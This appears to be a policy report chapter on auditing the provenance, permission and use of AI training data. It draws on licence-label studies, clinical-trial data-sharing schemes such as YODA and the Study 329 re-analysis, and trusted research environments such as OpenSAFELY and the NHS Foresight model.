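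Licence labels also change as people reuse data. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had a "sharealike" licence, which requires anyone who adapts the work to keep the same terms, the application kept a licence of that type in only 4.7% of chains. The study could include only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data, and the researchers do not know whether the rest are better or worse.

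Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets lacked the full licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. These omissions are less worrying than a wrong label, because an owner who forgot to attach the text may still be happy for others to use the data. But an auditor who has only the label does not have the document that grants permission and sets its conditions.

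### Checking permission without reading the records

These researchers could look up the authors' terms because the datasets were public. For private data, the auditor has to ask the data holder. In the hospital case, the auditor would contact each hospital, using contact details that did not come from the developer, and ask whether it supplied the data, how many records it sent, and whether the contract allows AI training. Journalists used a simpler version of this check on Surgisphere. If a confidentiality clause prevents the hospital from answering, the developer can agree to waive it, and the auditor should report any refusal.

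Asking every supplier would take an auditor a long time if the developer had thousands of them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes that a national public trust collect training data and license it to commercial developers, which would leave the auditor with one main supplier to ask. But the trust would collect much of its data by scraping the internet, so its answer would not show that individual writers had agreed to the use of their work.

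The auditor can next compare the totals in the contracts and delivery records with the size of the training set. Suppose the four hospitals delivered 1,060,576 records and later sent withdrawal notices for 12,000 patients, with one record each. The developer should have 1,048,576 records left, the number it declared. A larger training set would suggest an undeclared source. A matching total is weaker evidence, because the developer could have kept the 12,000 withdrawn records and dropped 12,000 others.

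To check consent, the auditor picks record codes at random from the delivery lists and asks hospital staff to find the matching consent forms. Sampling from the hospital's file of consent forms instead would miss any records that have no form. Staff can cover the medical details and show only the signature, the date and the version of the form. Thousands of patients will have signed the same few versions, so a lawyer can read the wording of each version once. As with forged records, a sample of 300 forms from one hospital would very probably reveal a fault that affects 1% of its records. To check every hospital this well, the auditor would need 300 forms from each, or 1,200 in all. If a hospital relies on a research exemption instead of consent, it has no forms to sample, so the auditor would read the approval and its conditions.

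A developer can also apply to Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies generative AI models whose developers obtained permission for their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all the data to be licensed for training by someone with the necessary rights, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The developer also needs a robust process for checking suppliers' rights and recording which data it used for each model. It pays a submission fee of $150 to $500 and an annual fee of $500 to $6,000, depending on its revenue.

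Fairly Trained reviews a written submission, may ask for more information, and reconsiders the certificate every year. Its description of the process does not mention inspecting the training data or contacting the suppliers. It relies on developers to report changes, although it can withdraw a certificate if new information emerges (Fairly Trained, *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?*). A customer therefore learns that a developer has described its sources to an outside organisation and that the description met the rules. An undated list on Fairly Trained's website names 13 certified companies and models. Most make music or audio, where a developer can often license a whole catalogue from one company, but the list also includes KL3M, a family of language models.

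Customers should check which model a certificate covers. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* notes that an image generator might combine three models, some of them from third parties, trained on different data. A certificate for one of the three would not show that the whole product was trained only on licensed images.

### When the facts do not settle permission

Technical records may not settle whether developers have permission to use a dataset, because permission is a legal judgement. Two auditors could agree on every fact about a dataset and still give opposite answers, for example when it has no licence. Mahari and colleagues argue that authors who attach no licence have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as available for commercial use. Jewitt and colleagues argue that without a licence the owner keeps all rights.

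Courts also disagree about when developers need permission. Some American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, instead of a licence. In 2025 one federal judge accepted Meta's fair use defence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and another rejected a smaller company's in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Reporting only that a developer "had permission" would hide this uncertainty. It would be more useful to report that the developer had licences for some of the data and relied on fair use for the rest, so that a court or a foreign regulator can apply its own law.

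Records are more useful for resolving disputes about a change of purpose, because the auditor can compare what people agreed to with what the developer did. Doctors raised such a dispute over the NHS's Foresight model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum had deceived its users by training a facial recognition tool on photos they had uploaded to its app. IAPP's *Leading corporations' proposed data provenance standards aims to enhance quality* reports that the commission ordered Everalbum to delete its algorithms, partly because the company could not show where it had obtained valid consent. A dated consent record for each user would have let an auditor find the problem before the company trained the tool, though it would not have made the training lawful if users had agreed only to photo storage.

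Records help least when the supplier had no right to provide the data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, calls one version of this "license laundering", in which someone who does not own a work redistributes it with an incorrect licence. The collection's compilers checked their sources but warn that some laundered works may remain. Books3, for example, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence, so an auditor who checked only the label would have concluded that anyone could use it.

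According to Jewitt and colleagues, a federal court held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. A signed delivery record from the supplier would not have revealed the piracy, since a pirate can sign one as easily as a publisher can. The auditor has to trace the contracts back to someone who owned the rights, and any supplier along the way may refuse to show its contracts.

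## What does controlled access to clinical trial data offer as a model?

Contracts and consent forms can show an auditor what a developer was allowed to do, but someone eventually has to examine the data itself. Medical researchers have a long-running arrangement for this called controlled access. Drug companies hold detailed records on the patients in their clinical trials, and approved researchers can analyse those records under contract for an approved purpose. Unlike a court inspection, this doesn't require a lawsuit. Three of these schemes are the YODA Project at Yale University, the non-profit Vivli, and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), a website that several drug companies share.

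### From request to result

*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) explains how YODA handles requests for data, mainly from trials run by Johnson & Johnson. Some of the paper's co-authors worked for companies that supplied the data. Another co-author is Harlan Krumholz, the cardiologist who doubted *The Lancet*'s reforms after the Surgisphere affair.

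A researcher first submits a proposal that names the team and describes the planned research. Several clinical researchers at YODA review it without knowing who sent it or who is funding the work. They ask whether the purpose is clear and scientific, and whether the requested data could answer the question. The company, also without knowing who is asking, checks whether the data exists and whether it can remove patients' identities. The company can point out problems, but YODA makes the final decision. YODA posts the approved proposal, its own reviews and the company's assessment on its website.

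The researcher's institution then signs a renewable one-year data use agreement with Yale. It forbids the researchers to identify patients, pass the data on, or use it for anything except the approved purpose. They must report any notable safety finding to the company, which has a legal duty to tell regulators. They analyse Johnson & Johnson's data on a secure online platform and cannot download it. Some users found the platform hard to learn and said programs occasionally closed and lost their work.

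When the project ends, the researchers must make their findings public, preferably in a journal. They must also give YODA a summary of the results, which it posts even if they never finish or publish the work. This rule would be valuable in an audit because it would prevent a developer from hiding an unfavorable result.

Companies have more say in the other two schemes. Vivli requires approval from the review panel and from every company whose data the researcher wants. On CSDR, the company first checks that a proposal meets its requirements, and an independent panel then reviews it. Some companies stay out of the panel's decisions. Bayer commits to this in its policy, which appears in *Long-term clinical outcomes in patients with CIS treated with interferon beta-1b*, but it limits sharing to medicines and indications approved in the United States and the EU since 2014.

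The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, recommended many of the same rules. Its report came out on 14 January 2015, the day YODA announced access to Johnson & Johnson's medical device data, according to Medtech Insight's *Clinical Trial Transparency Gets A Boost With J&J Agreement, IOM Report*. The institute called for data use agreements and independent review panels, and wanted members of the public to help run such schemes.

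### How often researchers get the data

The table combines YODA's figures from Ross and colleagues with those from Vivli (2026) and CSDR's *Metrics* (2024).

| | YODA (Johnson & Johnson trials) | Vivli | CSDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | August 2018 | October 2026 | April 2024 |
| Requests received | 100 | 2,233 | 757 |
| Approved | 90 | 1,054 | 484 |
| Refused, or told to resubmit | 0 | 281 | 117 |
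| Withdrawn or lapsed before access | 8 | 865 (at any stage) | 218 |
| Publications | 12 | 646 | 129 |

YODA has grown since 2018. By November 2024 it had approved 433 proposals, which had led to 154 publications, according to Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024).

Researchers abandoned far more requests on Vivli and CSDR than were refused. Delay may be one reason. Approval through Vivli usually takes two to five months, according to *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, a report on a Roche cancer trial. On CSDR, researchers waited an average of 5.5 months between submitting a proposal and getting the data, although that figure covers only four proposals from 2021. CSDR says one of the main causes of delay is the time researchers' own institutions take to review the agreement.

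Researchers may also have to wait before they can apply. According to a case study by FPF (2023), an American privacy organisation, Johnson & Johnson releases trial data through YODA 18 months after a study ends so that the original investigators can publish first. An AI developer could replace a model in that time, leaving an auditor to report on a product no longer in use.

Most researchers use these schemes for new research rather than to check earlier work. Only 24 of YODA's first 100 requests aimed to validate published findings. Most of the others were for studying new questions with existing data or combining several trials. An audit resembles the validation requests, and the best-known example of such work took place outside YODA.

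### The re-analysis of Study 329

Study 329 tested paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, on adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the trial. Starting in 1994, twelve psychiatric centres in North America gave 275 patients either paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo. Martin Keller and his co-authors concluded in 2001 that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

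In 2013, a group of researchers who wanted to correct misreported trials asked GSK whether it would publish a new account of Study 329. GSK did not offer one and defended the 2001 paper as the "honestly-held views" of its authors. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues therefore reanalysed the trial themselves and published the result in the *BMJ* as *Restoring Study 329* (2015).

The team had three kinds of evidence. GSK had already posted the clinical study report, its long internal account of the trial, on its website. It approved the team's analysis plan in December 2013 and let them use individual patient data through a remote desktop. After further negotiation, it added about 77,000 pages of case report forms, where the trial's investigators had recorded what happened to each patient.

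The team nicknamed the remote desktop "the periscope". It displayed the forms one page at a time, and the researchers could not print them, write notes on them or sort them. In practice only one person could do the work, with a second reviewer helping on unclear cases. They reviewed the forms of 93 patients, or 34% of the total, which the team estimated took about a thousand hours. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms.

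They chose 85 patients who had been listed as leaving the trial and eight more who were known to have become suicidal. That was a sensible way to look for unreported harm, but because the 93 were not picked at random, nobody can use the results to estimate how many errors the other 182 patients' forms contain.

The team found no benefit from paroxetine. On the main depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, scores fell by an average of 10.7 points in patients on paroxetine and 9.1 points in those on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and fell well short of the 4 points that the protocol, the plan written before the trial, had set as clinically meaningful. The company's own figures showed the same result. The only significant results in the 2001 paper came from four measures that were not in the protocol.

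The results on harm changed more:

| Patients taking paroxetine | 2001 paper | Company's study report | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Part of the increase came from counting rules. The 2001 paper had left out the less common events, and the new team used a different dictionary to classify symptoms. The choice of dictionary mattered a great deal because the company's had classed suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". The case report forms also contained 23 adverse events on paroxetine that were missing from the study report's lists, and so from the 481. Among placebo patients, the re-analysis counted two with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, one of them only a possible case.

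*Study 329* (Healy, 2015) reproduces a letter in which nine of the original authors rejected the re-analysis, along with Healy's reply. They said that they, not the company, had added the extra measures, before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. By then, they explained, specialists had come to doubt that the main scale worked well for young people. They also objected that the new team had used a classification system that did not exist at the time of the trial, and had not run statistical tests on the harms.

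David Healy, one of the re-analysts, answered that the team had repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of when the measures were added and had received none. He also pointed out that GSK had described the trial as negative when it submitted it to the American drug regulator in 2002. The re-analysts had competing interests too. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another member of the team, Jon Jureidini, for his opinion on documents from a lawsuit about Study 329.

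Readers can judge the dispute over benefit without deciding which side is more honest, because both sides accept the same figures and the protocol is public. They disagree about whether four late additions should count. The dispute over harm is harder for an outsider to settle because it depends on how someone read forms that only approved users could open. However, the team published its detailed tables and explained how it classified each suicidal event.

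The journal that published the 2001 paper took another ten years to attach a warning to it, doing so on 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and its publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026, while the lawyer was still waiting for the outcome of the journal's review, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). GSK had given the team access to the evidence, but the journal had no deadline for responding to their findings. An audit scheme for AI would need to specify in advance who must act on a bad result, and how soon.

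### Publishing the reports instead

Under its Policy 0070, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. Companies first anonymise the patients and remove details that the agency accepts as commercially confidential. Readers don't need a research question or a panel's approval, but they don't get the underlying data on each patient.

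Writing about Study 329, Le Noury and colleagues say they could re-analyse the drug's benefits from the clinical study report alone, but needed the case report forms to count the harms properly. A detailed public report on a training set might similarly let outsiders notice that a developer's totals did not add up, or that its conclusions did not follow from its figures. It would not reveal records that the developer had mislabelled or left out when compiling the report.

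### An access panel for training data

Suppose that, in the hospital case, an independent body modelled on YODA controlled access to the developer's training files.

YODA's reviewers are clinical researchers, but this panel would need a wider range of people, including someone who has built training datasets, a statistician, a data protection lawyer and representatives of the patients. None of them should work for the developer, the hospitals or a rival company. For a model trained on books, authors and publishers would take the patients' place.

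The panel could review requests without knowing who sent them, as YODA does, so that it treats a patients' group and a university alike. Someone outside the panel would still have to check the applicants' identities, because a competitor might use an audit to learn how the developer built its dataset. CSDR has rejected two proposals because of conflicts of interest or competitive risk.

An approved audit question would have to be narrow, such as "Do the files used in the final training run contain a record of any of the 12,000 patients who withdrew?" "Did the developer use the data properly?" is too vague to answer, and the panel should send it back, much as YODA asked for revisions to 36 of its first 100 requests. The proposal should also state which version of the model it concerns, which files and logs the auditor needs, and what counts as a match. The auditor might compare the hospitals'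 record codes first, then look for the same combination of birth date, admission date and diagnosis in case the developer had changed the codes. The developer claims to have used none of these records, so one confirmed match would disprove the claim.

Fixing all this before the auditor sees the data prevents the auditor from changing the test until it finds a problem. It also prevents the developer from claiming afterwards that the auditor picked a test the developer was bound to fail. The argument over Study 329's extra measures would have been much shorter if a dated protocol amendment had recorded them.

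Companies have covered the whole cost of YODA, and researchers have paid no fee for access. *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer* explains that Vivli's standard platform is free for the first 365 days and then carries a daily charge. Researchers still have to fund their own time, and the team that re-analysed Study 329 had no grant. For training data, the developer could pay the panel a fixed annual fee, and the panel could choose and pay the auditor, so that the developer would have no way to reward a favourable report.

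The time an audit takes would depend heavily on the question. Le Noury and colleagues spent almost 11 hours on each patient's forms, and at that rate an auditor would need more than 3,200 hours to read the files of 300 patients. Software could search for 12,000 record codes in a tiny fraction of that time, though the auditor would have to check possible matches by hand.

The panel could publish the question, its reasons for approving it, the auditor's method and the number of matches, while keeping the records secret. It should let the developer publish a reply but not block the report. According to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, YODA does not approve projects that use data for litigation or commercial interests. A developer would probably want the same rule in its data use agreement, and patients who were suing it would then have to rely on the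 court's own procedures. The agreement should, however, require the auditor to report unlawful use of patients' data to the data protection authority. YODA's researchers report safety findings only to the company, but that makes sense because drug companies must pass such findings on.

### Where training data differs from a trial

Trial schemes remove patients' identities before sharing data, and researchers promise not to restore them. This protects privacy but would make the search for the 12,000 patients impossible, because the auditor could not connect a hospital's list of withdrawals to the anonymised files. Under Roche's rules, nobody should even link its anonymised records to other companies' data. An audit body would have to keep coded identifiers and let the auditor match them under supervision. It would hold more sensitive data than YODA's researchers normally see, and would need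 a legal basis for doing so.

Trials also have a protocol. The re-analysts could show that the 2001 paper had departed from its protocol because they had a dated copy to compare it with. Few training sets have anything comparable. Developers often decide what to include and what to filter out as they go, so an auditor who finds an unexpected source may be unable to tell whether somebody broke a rule or no rule existed. Before training, a developer could register a plan that lists its sources, its reasons for excluding records and the permissions it relied on, then add any later changes as dated amendments.

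Auditors of trials also have a list of participants, which helps them spot missing data. Study 329 enrolled 275 people, each with a number, and the forms had numbered pages. The re-analysts could tell when pages were missing, and one form contained a note that pages 114 to 223 were absent. Signed delivery records from the four hospitals could give an auditor a similar list. A collection of scraped web pages has no fixed total to check against, so an auditor wouldn't notice if a developer handed over only 90% of it.

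Drug regulators also hold their own files on many trials. Healy could show that GSK had once taken a less favourable view of Study 329 by citing what the company had told the American regulator. AI developers in Europe must give the AI Office technical documentation if it asks, but this describes the data without including a copy. If a developer changed its files before an audit, there would usually be no earlier set to compare them with.

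Another difference is that researchers who re-analyse a trial generally accept that the patients existed and use the data to study a drug, whereas an auditor of training data asks whether the records are genuine and whether the developer used them. If Surgisphere had deposited its database with a controlled-access scheme, outside researchers might have noticed odd patterns in it, but they could have missed a plausible forgery.

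### What other people would have to take on trust

People who were not present must trust the panel to choose a competent auditor and the auditor to do the approved work. YODA's public proposals help with the second, because anyone can compare the plan with the publication. An abstract in *Peer Review Congress 2022* (2022) describes a study that did this for Johnson & Johnson's data, comparing the trials, objectives and statistical methods in researchers' requests with those in their publications. A researcher may have good reasons to change a question, but an auditor who did so without telling anyone could turn a failed test into a passed one.

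The schemes do not vouch for researchers' findings. *Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials*, which used data from Vivli and YODA, states that Vivli neither contributed to the paper nor approved it, and that the authors alone are responsible for interpreting YODA's data. A court that received an audit report on these terms would know that a panel had approved the question, but would have to trust the auditor for the result.

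A second auditor could reduce that problem. In its first project, in 2011, YODA commissioned two independent analyses of all the trial data on a bone-growth product made by the medical device company Medtronic. An AI panel could likewise commission two audits of a disputed claim and publish both results. Even with a single audit, the panel could keep the files and the method so that another approved person could repeat the work later, which is seldom possible after a court inspection. If two auditors with different loyalties reached the same result, a foreign regulator would have much better reason to believe it.

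Adding auditors cannot make up for files that the developer never deposited. Drug companies decide which trials to list, and researchers can ask about the others. By September 2022, researchers had asked companies on CSDR about roughly 1,790 unlisted studies, and the companies had refused 1,034. Refusal rates varied widely. GSK refused 86 of 303, and Eisai refused 61 of 67. Some refusals have ordinary explanations. Common reasons at YODA were that a trial was still running, had ended too recently, or was of a type the agreement did not cover. But the company writes the policy that defines what is covered. Vivli, for example, denied a proposal to predict how children and adolescents respond to antidepressants because it fell outside Pfizer's policy.

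Vivli's order of events would be a weakness in an audit because companies know the research question before they hand over the files. They begin uploading data after they have approved the request and the researcher has signed the agreement. In the hospital case, a dishonest developer could learn that the auditor planned to search for the 12,000 patients, then delete their records and upload the rest. To prevent this, the panel would have to take custody of the training files before it accepted any questions, or at least require the developer to publish a commitment to the files when training began.

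## What can a trusted research environment show an auditor?

An audit panel would need to take custody of the training files before anyone asked questions about them. Trusted research environments (TREs) already take custody of health data. A TRE is a secure computing facility where approved users analyse sensitive data without removing it, and staff check results before releasing them. The NHS calls its version a secure data environment. According to Denholm (2025), the NHS will no longer allow anyone to distribute copies of patient data without consent, so developers who want such data will increasingly have to train their models inside these environments.

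TRE operators usually describe their controls under five headings, the Five Safes:

- *Safe projects*: a reviewer has approved the purpose of the work.
- *Safe people*: the users have had training and have agreed to the rules.
- *Safe settings*: users work on computers that the operator controls, and cannot copy the data out.
- *Safe data*: the operator removes names and supplies only what the project needs.
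- *Safe outputs*: staff check each result before it leaves.

Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes how the British research programme applies these principles. Its access board approves only health research that fits the volunteers' consent. Researchers then get access under contract, for a fixed period, to the data their study requires, and the programme publishes a list of approved studies. These controls are meant to protect confidentiality, but they also produce dated records of who could use which data and why. An auditor can compare those records with a developer's claims.

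### One job in OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the records of English GP practices without browsing them. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed it during the COVID-19 pandemic, and NHS England is piloting its use for other diseases, such as cancer. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that supply GPs' computer systems.

The Bennett Institute's *The Past, Present and Future of OpenSAFELY* (2025) explains how a job runs on OpenSAFELY. A researcher with an approved project writes code to select the patients and details she needs and to produce her tables or graphs. OpenSAFELY generates random dummy data so she can test the code on her own computer. She then puts the code on GitHub and submits the job, and the system runs it on the real records without her involvement.

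She views the summary results in Airlock, a tool inside the secure environment that blocks very large files and certain file types. Many results never leave the environment, but if she wants to use a table in a paper, she asks for its release. At least two trained people then check that it could not reveal anything about an individual, and the system records the changes they ask for and her replies.

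Anyone can follow OpenSAFELY's jobs on a public website. An entry in its *Event log* for 12 September 2025 lists the name of a researcher on a University of Bristol project about events following COVID-19, the data centre, the start time and the progress so far (836 of 896 tasks). By June 2026, the request numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* had passed 26,300. The website also shows failed jobs, so a researcher can't run an analysis many times and hide the attempts that went badly. Researchers may develop their code in private, but must make it public once they share any results.

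The public log is only a summary. The detailed log files from each run stay inside the research environment because, as OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* warns, they can contain small amounts of patient-level data. An outsider can see that a job ran but needs approval to find out exactly what happened in it.

### Querying the files, or training inside

An auditor could use a TRE like this to query the developer's files. In the hospital case, the auditor would write a script that compares the record codes in the training files with the hospitals' list of 12,000 withdrawals. The auditor would then test the script on dummy data and ask the operator to run it.

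Output checkers often withhold small numbers, because a count of one or two patients can point to an individual. If three of the 12,000 withdrawn patients were in the files, the auditor might not be allowed to say so. The auditor only needs to know whether any were there, so it would be better to agree in advance that the search will report only "none" or "at least one". The search could also wrongly find nothing if the developer stored the codes in a different format, which an auditor who cannot look at the real files may not notice. To guard against this, the hospitals could name a few records that they know are in the files, and the auditor could check that the search finds them.

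An auditor can learn about the files from a search of this kind, but not about the model. If the developer also trains the model inside the TRE, the operator's logs provide evidence of which data the training program could access.

| Claim | Auditor queries files held in the TRE | Developer trains the model inside the TRE |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The auditor can compare totals, dates and record codes with what the hospitals say they sent. | If the hospitals send files straight to the TRE, its import log identifies each sender, and the developer cannot swap files on the way. |
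| Permission | The auditor can count records that lack a consent code, if the files include one. | The approval shows what purpose the reviewers accepted, but not whether the patients had agreed to it. |
| Use | None. The developer may have trained on other files. | The code and job logs can show which files the training program opened. |
| Completeness | The auditor can search for the 12,000 patients, but only in these files. | The import log limits what the developer could have added, provided that it also covers software and ready-made models. |

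A trusted research environment gives unusually good evidence of completeness, because few other methods restrict what a developer could have added. In the hospital case, the original deliveries included the withdrawn patients' records, so the operator should delete them from the training area and log the deletion before training starts. If the records are still there when training starts, the log shows only that the developer could have used them.

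### What happened to Foresight

Foresight, the health prediction model that NHS England paused in 2025, was trained inside a secure environment. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025) reports that the researchers trained the model on eight datasets in four days, using eight graphics processors. They set the model's 243 million parameters (the numbers a model learns) at random before training, so an auditor has no earlier training elsewhere to check. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided computing power but could not see the data or the model.

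An auditor would still have had reason to ask why Ellershaw's slides give a figure of about 8 billion medical events, while NHS England's page gives more than 10 billion. The researchers may have filtered some events out or kept them for testing, and the operator could check this in its logs.

The logs could not have settled the dispute over permission. *GP Data for Consented Research service* explains that NHS England had collected the GP data under a legal direction that covered only COVID-19 purposes. NHS England told Digital Health that Foresight came under a data sharing agreement with a consortium of researchers, and that a GP advisory group had reviewed this agreement. But a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), dates the group's advice to June 2020 and July 2021. A complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) by the privacy campaigners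 medConfidential (2025) says Foresight began only in 2023. It adds that the public register of data uses had a single line from 2020, which did not describe the project.

The agreement allowed the consortium's oversight committee, which included an NHS representative, to approve projects itself. NHS England's independent advisers did not review them individually. All the paperwork could therefore be in order even if the doctors truthfully said they had not known about any AI model.

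Two weeks after the pause, NHS England asked its advisers about eight other projects under the same agreement. The minutes, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), record that the group supported four and that a majority opposed the other four, because COVID-19 was not central enough or the purpose was too broad. The group also found that the documents for all eight were unclear about which datasets the researchers would use. If Foresight's approval was equally vague, an auditor would have had no definite list to compare with the access logs.

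Little about the official investigation is public. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that in September 2025 the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. The fullest account of the outcome, medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, is very hostile to the project. It says the ICO found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted that this was a COVID-19 project. It also alleges that every project in the consortium could access all the consortium's data, and that outsiders therefore cannot tell which datasets the model was trained on.

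The researchers published a preprint about Foresight in August 2026, while the project was still on hold. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions and begun to evaluate them before the pause, but had not yet asked to export any results.

Meanwhile, the government has widened the permitted uses of the same GP data. Directions issued in February 2026 require NHS England to share the data for health research beyond COVID-19, under certain conditions, according to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026). The directions apply to approved studies whose participants have agreed to take part or, if a participant lacks the capacity to decide, where someone consulted on their behalf supports it. Foresight used the records of almost everyone in England without asking them individually, so the directions probably would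 not cover it.

### Why a model is harder to release than a table

Foresight stayed inside its environment, but the developer in the hospital case wants to sell its model, so the operator would have to decide whether to release it. A checker can find counts that are too small by reading a table cell by cell, but nobody can tell from reading 243 million parameters whether some of them together encode a patient's history. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) concluded that TREs' existing output rules did not handle trained models satisfactorily.

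The problem is easiest to see in a decision tree, a simple model that sorts patients into groups by traits such as whether they are over 80 and whether they have diabetes, then makes one prediction for each group. If a group contains only one patient, the prediction is that patient's diagnosis, and anyone who knows her age and medical history can look it up in the model. Some widely used software allows groups of one by default.

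GRAIMATTER, a British research project, published recommendations in 2022 on how TREs should control the release of trained models. Researchers working on GRAIMATTER and a related project, SACRO, also developed free tools for checking models before release. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes these tools, which work at two stages.

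Before training, the software checks the researcher's settings against limits chosen by the TRE, such as a minimum group size, and warns if they are risky. This can save days of computing on a model that staff would never release. Where possible, the software also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. If a researcher later changes a setting to make the model look safer but doesn't retrain it, the software can detect the change.

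After training, the software attacks the model. It uses membership inference to guess which records were in the training data, including a worst-case version in which the attacker already has the model's answers for records known to be in or out. Another attack takes a record with one value missing, such as a diagnosis, and tries to infer it from the model's predictions. If this attack succeeds for 12% of the training records but only 8% of records the model has never seen, the ratio is 1.5, and anything above 1 counts as a leak. The ratio is more informative than the 12% alone because a useful model learns general patterns that help it guess correctly about anyone. Smith and colleagues also want checkers to look at the worst-affected patients, since a model can be safe on average and still expose a few people.

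A model that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks invented later, and the TRE operator cannot recall a released model. The model would also be harder to audit from outside, because auditors who use membership inference to find undeclared data rely on the same leaks that the operator is trying to remove.

The campaign group medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that large models should not leave the research environment at all. Researchers can test a model inside and publish what they learn from it, such as which patients benefit from a drug. Smith and colleagues object that if models cannot leave, other scientists cannot reproduce the results. Both positions have some merit for research, but a hospital cannot use a diagnostic model without having it. The operator could release the model and keep an identical copy inside, along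 with the training files, so that an auditor could examine them later. This would have to be planned from the start. NHS England's advisers warned in 2025 that the data behind the consortium's models would not be readily available once the programme ended.

### Remote queries to a company's data

Outside researchers have also queried data held by technology companies. This follows the idea of *structured transparency*, which *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) introduced as a way to get useful answers from sensitive data while limiting misuse. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes it as setting rules on which people may learn a piece of information, at what point, and how they may use it. In the hospital case, the auditor could be allowed to learn, before the model goes on sale, whether any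 of the 12,000 patients' records are in the training files, and to use the answer only in the audit report.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. The pilots were part of the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content online. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that independent researchers audited the two sites' recommendation algorithms. According to OpenDP, a project that supplied some of the software, LinkedIn made about 70 million rows of data available for remote queries. Each row represented the post ranked first in a user's feed during one session. The researchers could therefore study what the algorithm tended to promote without seeing anyone's feed. OpenMined says it has also set up such access at Reddit.

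An audit of training data would need different questions, and the privacy protection could make some of them hard to answer. OpenDP's software applies differential privacy by adding random noise to the answers, so that each one hardly changes if a single person is added or removed. With a common choice of noise (a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1), a count is wrong by more than 5 less than 1% of the time. If the developer had ignored all 12,000 withdrawals, the auditor would get an answer close to 12,000 and could rely on it. If only one withdrawn patient's record had been left in, the auditor might get an answer of 1, but could easily get the same answer when there was no such record.

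The researchers also had to rely on LinkedIn to load the right rows, just as inspectors in a lawsuit rely on the developer.

### Secure environments under European law

The EU is making environments like these compulsory for much of its health data. The European Health Data Space Regulation entered into force in March 2025, and its rules on reusing health data for research, including the training of AI systems, apply to most types of data from 26 March 2029. Some types, such as genomic data, follow in March 2031. National bodies will issue permits, and users will have to work in a secure processing environment. They may download only non-personal data from it, so a developer could not take out a trained model that retains personal data. The Commission must set the detailed technical requirements by 26 March 2027.

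The regulation requires each environment to log who had access and what they did, and it requires the national bodies to arrange regular audits, including by third parties. The logs must be kept for as long as necessary to verify the processing, but the fixed minimum for access logs is only one year. A dispute over a medical model could easily begin after that, so a permit for training should require the operator to keep the logs for as long as anyone uses the model.

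### Who vouches for the logs

A court or a foreign regulator that relies on these logs has to trust the operator that wrote them. Somebody with administrator rights could delete an entry or import a file without recording it. A public log like OpenSAFELY's makes later tampering riskier because outsiders can save copies and compare them. However, they cannot detect a job that was never logged. An operator could also use hardware that signs a report of the software it has loaded, which would move some of the trust to the chip's manufacturer.

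The operator should be independent of the developer, since a company that trains a model in its own secure environment is vouching for itself. Even a public operator may have an interest in the result. NHS England ran the environment where the researchers trained Foresight, and also promoted the model as "groundbreaking". An auditor should test the controls by trying to take a harmless file out of the environment without approval, because an operator's claim to follow the Five Safes is not enough. According to medConfidential, UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, made this claim while its analysis platform still had a function for downloading data.

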